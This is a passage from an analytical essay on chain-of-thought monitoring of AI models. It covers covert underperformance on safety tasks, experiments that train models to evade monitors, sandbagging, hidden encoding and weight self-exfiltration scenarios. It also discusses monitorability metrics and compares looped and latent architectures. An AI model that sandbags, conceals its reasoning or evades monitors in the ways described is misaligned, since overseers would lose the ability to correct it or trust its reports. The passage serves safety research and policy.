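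The chain of thought revealed some of this. The gap was 5 percentage points when OpenAI excluded open refusals, and still 4.7 points when it also excluded cases with an explicit decision in the text to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only after OpenAI excluded every case with even a brief ethical doubt. A monitor that looked for a stated decision would therefore have missed nearly all of the problem. One that flagged any doubt would have caught far more, but probably with many false alarms. Doubts appeared in 7.9% of the reasoning on OpenAI employees' own safety-related requests, compared with 0.25% for explicit decisions to withhold help without telling the user. The doubts may also just mark the tasks that looked most dangerous, without causing the problem.

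OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically underperforming. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, but could not rule out motives that the text does not express. The blogger thezvi collects other researchers' reactions in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, thinks safety research resembles things the model has learned to refuse, but not closely enough for it to refuse openly. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help. Both can be right, since a model can have a harmless motive and still conceal what it does.

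Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, so it is an imperfect example of ordinary text reasoning. But the gap between safety and capabilities tasks grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, which suggests that training produced it. A model without recurrent depth could presumably learn the same behavior.

### Drift and hidden encoding

There is less evidence of drift. The Decoder reports that in the OpenAI and Apollo study, words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" appeared far too often in the models' reasoning, often with several meanings that were hard to determine. An overseer who reads a worry about "watchers" in a model's reasoning has to guess what the word means, so the passage is a poor basis for raising an alarm.

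Reasoning text from these models was still useful. In one case from the same study, a model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five answers, two of them deliberately wrong. This is a success for oversight, because the submitted answers alone would have looked like ordinary ignorance, though The Decoder presents the case as a sign that reasoning and action are diverging.

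If the reasoning text drifts further from readable English, another AI model might be able to follow it when people cannot. Julian Schulz considers this in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* and points out that overseers would then have to trust the model reading the text. They would need separate evidence that this model was competent and reliable, which is harder to establish than whether a paragraph of English mentions a stolen file.

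Hidden encoding would be the hardest failure to notice, and the evidence for it comes mainly from experiments in which researchers set out to produce it. Schulz summarises one such series by Emmons and colleagues (2025), who gave models increasing help in evading a monitor. They explained how the monitoring worked, suggested strategies, provided unmonitored space for planning, and used an automated search for better strategies. Finally, they trained models directly against the monitor with reinforcement learning. The models had some success with specific plans and more with the automated search. With enough reinforcement learning, they evaded the monitor completely.

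No developer would knowingly train a model that way, but a developer can apply weaker pressure of the same kind by accident, for instance by penalising suspicious-looking reasoning. Schulz calls it an open problem to compare the pressure in such an experiment with the pressure in ordinary training, so developers can't yet tell how close their own training comes to the dangerous amount.

For the newest models, the evidence on whether they encode hidden reasoning in their text is mildly reassuring. OpenAI says it has not seen Astra conceal reasoning inside text that looks unrelated. It also says Astra could evade chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding based largely on tests that instructed the model to do so. A model that doesn't encode its reasoning can evade these monitors only by leaving things out of its chain of thought, and OpenAI thinks this may limit evasion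 to tasks that need little reasoning.

### What models can do without writing

That limit is less reassuring the more a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Emmons and colleagues distinguish CoT-as-computation, where the model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer, from CoT-as-rationalization, where it does not. According to Schulz's account of their findings, models' written reasoning was faithful when they needed it and unreliable when they did not.

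This explains much of the evidence on omission. A model can adopt a professor's opinion, recognise a familiar benchmark or put less effort into a task without a long calculation, but planning a theft of its own weights over several days ought to require one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites Emmons and colleagues together with a METR paper whose title makes the same point, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*.

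*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how much planning models can do without writing out their steps. Its puzzle uses a network of several equally long branches that run out from a central point. The model receives the network's links and the name of the point at the end of one branch, and must name the first point on that branch. All branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the whole path before it answers, and longer branches require more internal steps. With four branches, random guessing is right 25% of the time.

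The researchers trained each model on branches of a single length and corrected only its final answers. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to handle three steps but failed abruptly at four, and adding layers did not help. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which are many thousands of times larger, reached five steps after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which outsiders cannot fine-tune, reached seven with worked examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. The criterion was generous, because a model passed at a given length if it did detectably better than chance with any one of five branch counts. When models could write out the path, they solved 20 steps, the most the researchers tried, after only 20 training updates.

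These results support the argument from necessity, but the ceiling comes from training more than from architecture. Models trained on puzzles with six, seven or eight steps learned nothing useful, yet models trained on five steps could solve puzzles with up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems performed at least 15 steps almost perfectly in a single pass. The layers could evidently carry out more steps than the models learned to use on their own. A developer could therefore raise the ceiling by changing the training data, perhaps without intending to, and this would not trigger any rule about architecture.

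Newer models may already have made these figures out of date. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra could do far more mathematics without written reasoning than any earlier GPT model, although some of the problems may have leaked into its training data. Outside researchers cannot easily repeat the path-finding test on GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI does not offer the public a mode without reasoning. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November 2026, shows more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

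### A safety case in two parts

Schulz's roadmap uses the argument from necessity to build a safety case that can tolerate a good deal of unfaithfulness. Most safety arguments so far have relied on inability, meaning the model cannot cause a catastrophe at all. That stops being true as models improve, so Schulz divides the argument into two claims.

- **Inability without writing:** the model cannot cause a catastrophe when it works without its chain of thought.
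- **Visibility:** if the model uses its chain of thought for dangerous reasoning, a monitor will catch it.

Schulz's example is a model that might copy itself to an outside server. The developer first tests whether the model can do this without written reasoning. If it cannot, any real attempt must involve written planning, and the developer needs a monitor that reliably flags it. It doesn't matter if the model leaves a professor's hint out of its answer to a biology question or fills pages with irrelevant reasoning. It may even do some latent reasoning, as long as that isn't enough to do anything dangerous. The table shows how each failure affects the two claims.

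| Failure | Inability without writing | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| The model omits something it never needed to write | Fails if the unwritten part is enough to do serious harm | Unaffected |
| The model writes its working but omits its purpose | Unaffected | Fails if the working looks innocent |
| Drift | Unaffected | Weakens as the monitor understands less |
| Hidden encoding | Unaffected | Fails without any visible sign |
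| More latent reasoning | Fails once the hidden steps are enough | Less text for the monitor to read |
| Deliberate underperformance in tests | May seem to hold when it does not | May seem to hold when it does not |

Omission can therefore undermine both claims, depending on what the model leaves out. A task may require the model to write out its reasoning without requiring it to write anything incriminating. An agent planning to copy itself might need to note the server's free disk space and backup times, which a system administrator would also note. The visibility claim is strongest when the dangerous part of the task is also the difficult part, and weaker when the aim is simple and only the routine work around it is long. Monitoring the model's actions as well as its reasoning can partly compensate for these omissions.

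The inability claim is hard to test because a test can either overstate or understate what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Blocking only the designated reasoning section can overstate it, because the model can still do its working in the reply to the user. Cutting off all output before the answer can understate it. Schulz cites work showing that some models do better when they emit meaningless filler, since the extra positions give them room for more parallel computation.

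Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the most serious problem, because it could invalidate the tests behind both claims. A model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose and appear unable to act without writing, or unable to encode its reasoning. Opus 4.6 shows that a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Transformer quotes OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety document published with the model, as saying that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Schulz notes that researchers have proposed countermeasures but not yet validated them.

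How demanding the tests need to be depends on how the developer uses the monitor. Schulz argues that if the developer relies on the monitor to stop a deployed model, the model must fail to evade it even with every kind of help a prompt can provide, because deployed models will come across published research on evasion. A developer that uses the monitor only while looking for bad tendencies before release can keep that research away from the model, so a weaker test is enough. Astra's results under adversarial conditions are therefore a bigger problem for monitoring in deployment than for testing before release.

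### Whether imperfect text justifies further scaling

Korbak and colleagues accept that chain-of-thought monitoring misses some misbehaviour but still recommend investing in it alongside other methods. If Schulz's two claims hold, that a model cannot do serious harm without writing out its reasoning and that a monitor reliably catches written attempts, the developer has a reasonable case for continuing even if the model routinely conceals minor things. The Frontier Model Forum's recommendation to make monitorability a key metric in development and deployment decisions fits this approach. Demanding complete faithfulness would rule out every current model, and no other method of oversight is complete either.

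The argument is better suited to deploying a model than to scaling up. A developer can test the two claims on an existing model, but the next model's ability to work without writing will be different, and nobody can measure it in advance. Forecasts have already failed: the path-finding results suggested that scale adds only a few internal steps, but within months Astra's results pointed to a much larger jump. A safety case for today's model can justify training the next one only if the developer stops to test along the way or leaves a wide margin.

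A halt aimed only at latent reasoning would require neither. It would not formally authorize further scaling, but a developer that kept to ordinary transformers could present this as compliance and keep scaling. It could then lose the same oversight through larger models that need to write out less of their reasoning, or through reinforcement learning that teaches a model to omit parts of it. Critics are right that such a halt would let scaling continue on weak evidence, but that is an objection to making latent reasoning the only trigger. It doesn't show that developers should be free to adopt latent reasoning, since adopting it would make both claims harder to defend.

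In September 2026, after the press reports about Astra's architecture, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that reading a model's chain of thought had always been too fragile, and called it "an unacceptable backstop for long-term AI safety". He thought the effort to protect the chain of thought was worthwhile but rejected the principle that it must stay legible to people. He argued that work on making models understandable should go far beyond the chain of thought. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a method's eventual failure is no reason to break it early if it is useful now and has no long-term replacement. Achiam answered that coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique was itself a bad strategy.

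Shavit and Achiam disagree mainly about what developers would do with the extra time that readable text gives them. If developers would use it to build better methods, Shavit's position is stronger, and a temporary halt on latent reasoning makes sense. If they would come to depend on the text and neglect the alternatives, Achiam's warning applies, and the same halt could make them feel safer than they are. Achiam's argument doesn't support unrestricted scaling in either case. If the chain of thought is too fragile to rely on, a developer with nothing better has less reason to continue, whatever architecture it uses.

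## How monitorability is measured and where a trigger value could be set

A rule that halts development when readable reasoning declines needs a numerical measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one in detail, using a test suite from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan and colleagues. In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. A grader supplies the correct answer.

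The suite contains three types of test. In an intervention test, the researchers change the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the model's answer. In a process test, the model gets a task with only a few valid solutions, such as a physics problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor identifies the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) describes another test of this type. The model gets a question about a chart with the image removed, and the monitor predicts whether the model's answer will acknowledge that the chart is missing.

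### The formula, with invented numbers

OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model does 200 coding tasks, cheating on 50 and working honestly on 150. The monitor flags 40 of the 50 cheating runs, a true positive rate of 0.80. It also wrongly flags 15 of the honest runs and clears the other 135, a true negative rate of 0.90. The score is the product of the two rates, 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it never clears an honest run. A monitor that flags runs at random scores at most 0.25 on average, so a score near 0.25 is no better than chance.

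The score does not depend on how rare misconduct is. If one real run in 10,000 involves cheating, this monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms for every cheating run, which it has an 80% chance of catching. A rule meant to protect deployment would work better if it set a tolerable false-alarm rate and tracked the share of misconduct the monitor catches at that rate.

Intervention tests need a correction, because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint caused. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times without a hint and picks option C 20 times. With a hint pointing to C, it picks C 60 times. About 20 of those 60 answers would probably have been C anyway, so the hint accounts for at least 40, or two-thirds. If the monitor finds the hint's influence in 24 of the 60, or 40%, the corrected hit rate is 0.40 ÷ 0.67 = 0.60. In general, with p₁ and p₀ as the rates of the hinted answer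 with and without the hint:

- R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁, the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must have influenced
- corrected hit rate = detected share ÷ R, capped at 1

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, derive this and point out that R is a lower bound, because the hint may also have influenced some of the answers that would have been C without it. The corrected rate can therefore make a model look more monitorable than it is.

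The correction also becomes unstable when the hint has little effect. If the model picks C 20 times without the hint and 22 times with it, R is only 0.09. Two detections among the 22 answers then give a perfect score, and no detections give zero. Researchers exclude such cases, but their cutoffs differ, so two laboratories could use the same formula and publish different scores for the same model. Bürger and colleagues require an effect of more than 8 percentage points, while *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) averages over every question with an effect above zero. OpenAI doesn't report an intervention result if fewer than 10% of instances show a detectable effect, or an outcome result if there are fewer than three positive cases.

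They may also disagree about false alarms. Bürger and colleagues report only the hit rate because intervention experiments seldom show which answers the hint did not influence. That is reasonable for research but would be a poor choice for a stopping rule, because a developer could pass by using a monitor that flags everything.

### When the model needs its text and still omits the reason

According to the argument from necessity, a monitor can catch whatever a model has to write down. Bürger and colleagues tested this on hard prediction tasks, including diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's symptoms, measurements and personal details. They kept only the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without first writing out its reasoning, so the text could not be a justification for an answer the model already had.

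Even so, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the models almost never mentioned either. A likely explanation is that a model needs the text for one part of the problem, such as converting laboratory values to familiar units, and can then take the patient's sex into account in a single forward pass.

Bürger and colleagues therefore replace the question of whether the text is necessary with a scale of four levels:

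| Level | What the model needs the text for |
|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing |
| 1 | Reaching the answer |
| 2 | Processing the thing the monitor is looking for |
| 3 | Many consecutive steps devoted mainly to that thing |

Monitoring failures have been found at levels 0, 1 and 2 in models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. Monitoring is expected to become reliable at level 3 if the run of steps is long enough, unless training has taught the model to control or obscure its text. A plan to steal weights over several days probably belongs at level 3, but a slight bias in a diagnosis does not. A test suite full of elaborate plots would therefore give the same model a much higher score than one full of small biases. A trigger value means little without a fixed mix of tasks, and separate values for each level would be better still.

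### Reading a fall in the score

Suppose the monitor in the coding example now catches only 30 of the 50 cheating runs, so the score drops from 0.72 to 0.54. This could happen for several reasons, and researchers can check for each.

| Possible cause | What a check would find |
|---|---|
| The model writes down less of its intent | The gap remains with the same monitor, the same tasks and chains of equal length |
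| The monitor is weaker | The previous model's saved transcripts also score lower |
| The tasks have become easy for a stronger model | The model now solves them with its reasoning switched off |
| The model writes shorter chains | The gap closes when researchers compare chains of equal length |
| Chance | The gap disappears with more runs |

If a monitorability score falls because of a weaker monitor or chance, the decline is a measurement error. The other causes are real losses of monitorability, even when they have an innocent explanation. OpenAI found that scores generally rise with the length of the chain of thought, and it attributes most of Astra's decline to shorter chains. That explanation helps its researchers look for a remedy, but shorter chains still give a monitor in deployment less to read. A trigger should therefore use scores from the settings people actually use, and comparisons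 at equal length should be used to diagnose the cause of a decline.

The monitor can also misread good evidence. On one coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol lost points because the monitor flagged honest runs in which the model had tried a hack and then removed it.

OpenAI runs each test with monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or both. If a monitor that sees everything scores 0.80 and one that sees only actions and outputs scores 0.75 (again invented numbers), the reasoning text adds just 0.05, and losing it would weaken monitoring only slightly. In OpenAI's tests, the gap was substantial. It therefore makes sense for a rule to protect both this gap and the score of the monitor that sees everything.

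### Controllability

Controllability tests measure whether a model can deliberately change its reasoning text. Researchers give the model a problem, tell it to reason in a certain way, such as in capitals or without a particular word, and count how often it complies. In one example from Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), a research note for METR, the model must work through a question about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle without using the word "uncertainty". A rising score is a bad sign because a model that can keep a word out of its reasoning may also be able to keep a plan out.

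Scores used to be very low. Nishimura-Gasparian gives 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and the news site Forkast reports 60.9% for Astra. His own experiment suggests that the low scores were always easy to raise. He trained four open models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions, and their average score on a different set of instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. A developer is unlikely to train for this on purpose, but the small number of examples suggests that ordinary training could have the same effect by accident. He did not test whether the trained models were harder to monitor.

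Low scores also partly reflect how a model habitually opens its reasoning. Van Deventer and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B put 99.89% of its probability on starting with "Okay", which already breaks an instruction to write in capitals. When the researchers banned "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word, average compliance rose from 7.8% to 25.4%, and adding a worked example raised it to 49.0%. The standard test had therefore underestimated the model's control. A later model could also score higher just by opening its reasoning differently, without being better at concealment.

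Controllability is less closely linked to monitorability than one might expect. Van Deventer and colleagues compared the two across twelve models, measuring monitorability with the physics test in which the monitor identifies theorems. Models that were better at leaving things out tended to be less monitorable (correlations of −0.37 and −0.55), while those better at adding text or changing its style tended to be more monitorable (0.29 to 0.74). Twelve models is a small sample, several of the monitorability tests are noisy, and on others nearly all the models score close to the top or bottom of the scale. The researchers treat the correlations as descriptive only.

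That is too little to justify basing a halt on an average controllability score. The tasks about leaving things out should have a separate score, and a sharp rise in it would be a good reason to test directly whether the model can evade a monitor.

### Capability without written reasoning

A model that can reason more without writing it down gives a monitor less to read. Researchers can measure this ability by making the model answer immediately and finding its time horizon, which is how long a person would take on problems the model solves half the time. An early Redwood Research test, which covered only mathematics, found a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more subjects and finds that the horizon doubles roughly once a year. That is about half as fast as METR's horizon for models allowed to write out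 their reasoning, which doubled every 182 days. The two rates diverged after GPT-4, when most progress began to come from written reasoning.

This measure rises partly because better models do better at everything. Redwood Research therefore proposes comparing it with overall capability, and suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. A developer would compute the index once with written reasoning and once without, and compare the gains with the historical pattern. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gain of 10 points overall has usually come with a gain of 5 points without written reasoning. If a new architecture gains 10 points overall and 9 without written reasoning, the extra 4 are a sign that it has moved reasoning out of the text.

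This comparison suits a rule about architectures because it separates the effect of a design from ordinary progress. But it can't replace an absolute limit, because steady growth along the old trend can undermine a safety case even without a new architecture.

A rise can also come from leaked test questions or better memory for facts, and Redwood Research concedes that some of its questions test recall. Weak testing makes the ability look smaller than it is, so the proposal includes substantial fine-tuning on similar tasks first. The measure shows only how much a model could do without writing out its reasoning, so it can't establish that the model hides anything.

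### Legibility, and the perplexity data

OpenAI's suite measures legibility, or how well a reader can follow the text, only indirectly, through the monitor's mistakes. A more direct test would give the same reasoning to a strong monitor and a weak one. If the strong monitor still finds the misconduct but the weak one no longer does, the text has probably become harder to follow. Redwood Research suggests checking how obvious real misbehaviour is to a weak, trusted monitor, and looking for the largest step of reasoning that the model left out. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* adds a check on whether the answer depends on the written draft. A fall in that dependence would suggest that the model is doing less of its reasoning in the text, but easier questions could produce the same result.

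In November 2026, OpenAI released another measurement that looks relevant at first glance. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how well each of the company's models predicts the next token in text kept out of training. Lower perplexity means better predictions. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

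These figures measure how well a model predicts OpenAI's internal code, not how legible its chain of thought is. Pachocki notes that reasoning in writing does not improve the score at all. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one reasoned in clear English and the other in vectors. Researchers could also calculate the perplexity of the chain of thought itself, based on how well an ordinary language model predicts it. Private shorthand would probably raise that perplexity, but so would an unusual argument written clearly. A message concealed in normal prose might not raise it at all.

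Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough, for example with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Reaching a given level of capability would trigger the halt, and adequate oversight would be the condition for resuming. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that perplexity covers only the initial training and is "missing at least half the picture". GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although reasoning models arrived between them, so a perplexity limit could have missed the change that made readable reasoning so important.

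### What a trigger value needs

A value such as 0.60 is meaningless until the rule specifies how to measure it. The rule needs a baseline, which should be an earlier model that the developer keeps and retests on the same tasks at the same time as the new one. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) holds the decoding settings, the answer-checking method and the monitor constant when it compares runs with and without a hint. A comparison between two models must also hold these constant.

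Replacing the monitor with a better one can hide a real decline in the text's monitorability, but keeping an old one for years understates the protection that overseers have. A developer could run both, using the old monitor to detect changes in the model and the best available one to check whether oversight still works.

In the coding example with 50 cheating and 150 honest runs, the scores of two equally monitorable models can differ by about 0.15 by chance alone. Ten times as many runs would reduce that margin to about 0.05, not counting uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If a rule halts development only when a developer's own test proves a decline, the developer benefits from running a small, noisy test. A rule meant to treat doubt as a reason to stop should instead let development continue only when the test rules out an excessive decline, which requires the developer to run a large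 test.

The rule must also specify how hard testers should try to draw out a model's hidden ability. Redwood Research describes a series of increasingly strong methods. Testers first ask the model to do a harmful side task without getting caught. They then search for a better prompt, then fine-tune the model to evade the monitor, and may finally train it heavily to do so. Some fine-tuning seems necessary, since a model might otherwise fail on purpose. A better testing method can lower the score even if the model hasn't changed, which is another reason to retest the old model alongside the new one.

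Any published threshold also gives the developer a reason to train its models for the test. A model could learn to mention hints from professors and still say nothing about a stolen file. The defence is to keep the tasks secret, have outsiders write some of them, and compare the results with misconduct found in real use. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction. According to thezvi, it signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, and Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed from the published report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

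A measured trigger needs a trained model, so the timing of the first tests also matters. Redwood Research proposes testing internal prototypes as soon as they match the best public models from six months earlier. A developer could then abandon an architecture before its largest training run.

### A floor or a permitted drop

An absolute floor halts development when the score falls below a fixed value. A permitted-drop rule halts it when a new model scores more than a set amount below the previous one. If the starting score is 0.72 and each new model may lose 0.05, five models in a row can comply while the score falls to 0.47. A floor of 0.60 would have stopped the third model, at 0.57. But that floor would also let a single model fall from 0.72 to 0.61 without triggering a halt, and one would expect a sudden drop like that from a change of architecture.

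A floor is easier to connect to a safety case, because it can be set as the share of misconduct the monitor has to catch. The right value depends on the harm. Catching 80% of suspicious steps may be enough when an attack takes many steps, but far too little when it takes one. No one has yet shown how to derive a single value for a whole suite of tasks, and the floor would need recalculating whenever the tasks changed. A permitted drop from the previous model's score would not need recalculating, since both models take the same new test, but it sets a lower standard for a developer whose last model was already hard to monitor.

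The sensible combination is to halt when monitorability has fallen by more than a set amount from one fixed reference model, and to investigate when it falls by a smaller amount between one model and the next. Evan Hubinger's proposed test-based gate would need a pass mark of the same kind. OpenAI has already made a promise that resembles a limit on total decline. It "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up in unfamiliar situations, but it has not said what the limit is.

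Outsiders can check compliance with a limit only if developers publish their scores. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers create and publish standard monitorability evaluations and, once these exist, report the results in model cards as appropriate. It also said the scores should guide decisions about algorithms, data and architecture. For example, a developer might turn down a slight gain in capability because the change would make the chain of thought much less legible. But the Forum's brief sets no threshold and allows other considerations to override its advice. The Forum also declined to recommend publishing the chains of thought themselves, because public attention could push developers to tidy them up. That is a good reason, but without the chains of thought, outsiders can't recalculate a score unless they have special access.

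OpenAI now does much of what the brief recommends. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first OpenAI model released with a controllability score, and the Astra card adds monitorability results by test, type of monitor and length of reasoning. Microsoft has followed OpenAI in publishing a perplexity figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same data, but perplexity measures capability, not monitorability. The audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found gaps in what all three disclose, so there are not yet comparable scores for setting a limit across companies.

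## Experiments comparing looped and latent models with text-reasoning models

Researchers can also compare architectures by using the same tasks and the same monitor for each. Ideally, they would train two models on the same data to the same level of skill, with one doing more of its reasoning in vectors, and measure how much the monitor detects in each. Experiments published between August and October 2026 approximate this in different ways.

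### More loops in the same model

The cleanest comparison is in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, an October 2026 paper by three researchers at the University of Illinois. They varied only the number of loops per token in the 1.4- and 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro models, comparing the usual four with six and eight. The larger model has 48 layers, so each token makes 192 layer passes with four loops and 384 with eight.

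The researchers used 865 questions from MonitorBench, a benchmark for monitorability. For five tasks (logic, science, engineering, health, and safety), they gave the model the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. For the other three (knowledge, preferences, and law), they added a condition that the answer should take into account. The model answered each question four times under ordinary prompts and under two kinds of prompt that told it to hide the influence of the added information. A monitor, Qwen3.8-27B, then judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on that information. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the chains of thought for the logic task, and all three monitors agreed more than 90% of the time.

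When the prompt called for concealment, the monitor detected less on three of the eight tasks as the number of loops increased. The table shows the smaller model's corrected hit rates, in percent, under one of the two concealment prompts.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 |

The larger model and the other concealment prompt showed similar declines. In one logic puzzle, the chain of thought referred to the user's guess 22 times with four loops, 6 times with six, and never with eight. Scores on the other five tasks did not decline consistently. On the three tasks with an added condition, the model's final output revealed significantly less as the loops increased, while its chain of thought revealed about as much. Losing the chain of thought on those tasks would therefore hurt a monitor more at eight loops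 than at four.

Neither greater skill nor shorter text seems to explain the declines. Under the same concealment prompt, the smaller model's average accuracy was 66.7% with four loops and 67.2% with eight, and its chains of thought grew from 3,745 to 4,177 tokens. Across 32 combinations of task, model and prompt, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy or length. Shorter text may still have contributed in some cases, such as the logic task, where the larger model wrote 16% less with eight loops than with four. But the smaller model wrote slightly more on that task, and its monitorability score still fell by 36 points.

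The size of these declines is uncertain. The logic task has only 50 questions, and the score uses only those on which the guess improved accuracy at all three depths. With four attempts per question, a single lucky answer can be mistaken for an effect of the guess. The direction of the change is more convincing because it was the same for both models and both concealment prompts. Eight loops is twice Ouro's normal setting, and a model trained with eight might behave differently, but Ouro's accuracy held up, so the extra loops did not simply break the model.

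### A looped model beside ordinary ones

The Ouro experiment measured the effect of adding loops to a looped model. To find out whether looped models are harder to monitor than ordinary ones, the same researchers compared Nanbeige4.2-3B with six models that don't loop. Nanbeige has 22 layers and runs them twice, for an effective depth of 44. The researchers chose two of the ordinary models to match its parameter count, two its number of stored layers, and two its effective depth.

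Nanbeige was no harder to monitor than the other six models. Under ordinary prompts it averaged 81.4%, while the others averaged between 67.2% and 76.9%. When the models were told to conceal the influence, Nanbeige averaged 78.8% and the others between 66.2% and 79.3%. Scores varied widely between tasks. Under the concealment prompt, Nanbeige had the highest score of the seven on logic, at 84%, but scored only 45% on safety, where one of the ordinary models reached 63%.

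This evidence is weaker than the Ouro results because the seven models differ in training data, later training, attention design and ability, any of which could hide an effect of looping. Nanbeige also loops only once more than an ordinary model, so the comparison provides little evidence about designs with many loops.

Nick Kuhn, evhu and Alek Westover suggest otherwise in a forum post of 18 September 2026 titled *Deep recurrent models less are robustly CoT-monitorable than normal CoT models in a setting*. The October paper cites it as early work on looping through post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. The post's title limits the claim to deep recurrence and one setting, so it could be right about deeply recurrent models even if two passes through a short stack of layers do no harm.

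### Replacing the text with vectors

Looped models still write out a chain of thought. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tests what happens without that text by comparing four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about one billion parameters. One answers directly, one writes out its reasoning, and two reason in vectors, as Coconut does. One of the latent versions uses CODI, which learns from a version of itself that reasons in text. The other uses SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder trained to turn each vector back into a written step.

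The researchers again gave each model the correct answer as the user's suggestion. They counted a case as hint-reliant if the model gave that answer only with this hint. The latent models were unsuitable for this test at first. On GSM8K, seeing the correct answer lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore trained all four versions to use hints, and accuracy with a hint then exceeded 93% on both GSM8K and ECQA, a set of common-sense questions.

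They compared monitors that read text with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. They scored both by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hint-reliant case than to a randomly chosen case without reliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The first number in each table cell, derived from the reported changes, is for the kind of data the monitor was trained on. The second is for a new dataset of the same general type.

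| Model's reasoning | Maths, output text | Maths, probe | Questions, output text | Questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Written | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| Vectors (CODI) | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.78 → 0.64 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| Vectors (SIM-CoT) | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.79 → 0.62 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

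In mathematics, written reasoning clearly helped a monitor that could read only the output, because the model often calculated one answer and then gave the hinted one. Its final answer contradicted its last calculation in 79% of cases where it relied on the hint and 4% of the others. When Ferreira and colleagues translated the latent models' vectors into words with a simple method called the logit lens, a text monitor trained on those words closed most of the gap. SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder did not improve detection.

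On the common-sense questions, written reasoning gave no such advantage, because a model can usually find a plausible argument for any suggested answer. To check that contradictions made the difference, the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with unrelated reasoning, and the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. The translated vectors were little use here, and SIM-CoT's decoder collapsed into a repeated pattern beginning with "People".

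Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the level of access to the model matter more than whether it reasons in text or vectors. That holds for a developer that can train probes on its own model. Someone who sees only the output loses useful evidence when the model stops writing out its mathematical reasoning. The probes were also less reliable on latent models when the data changed. For example, SIM-CoT's probe did little better than guessing on the new common-sense questions.

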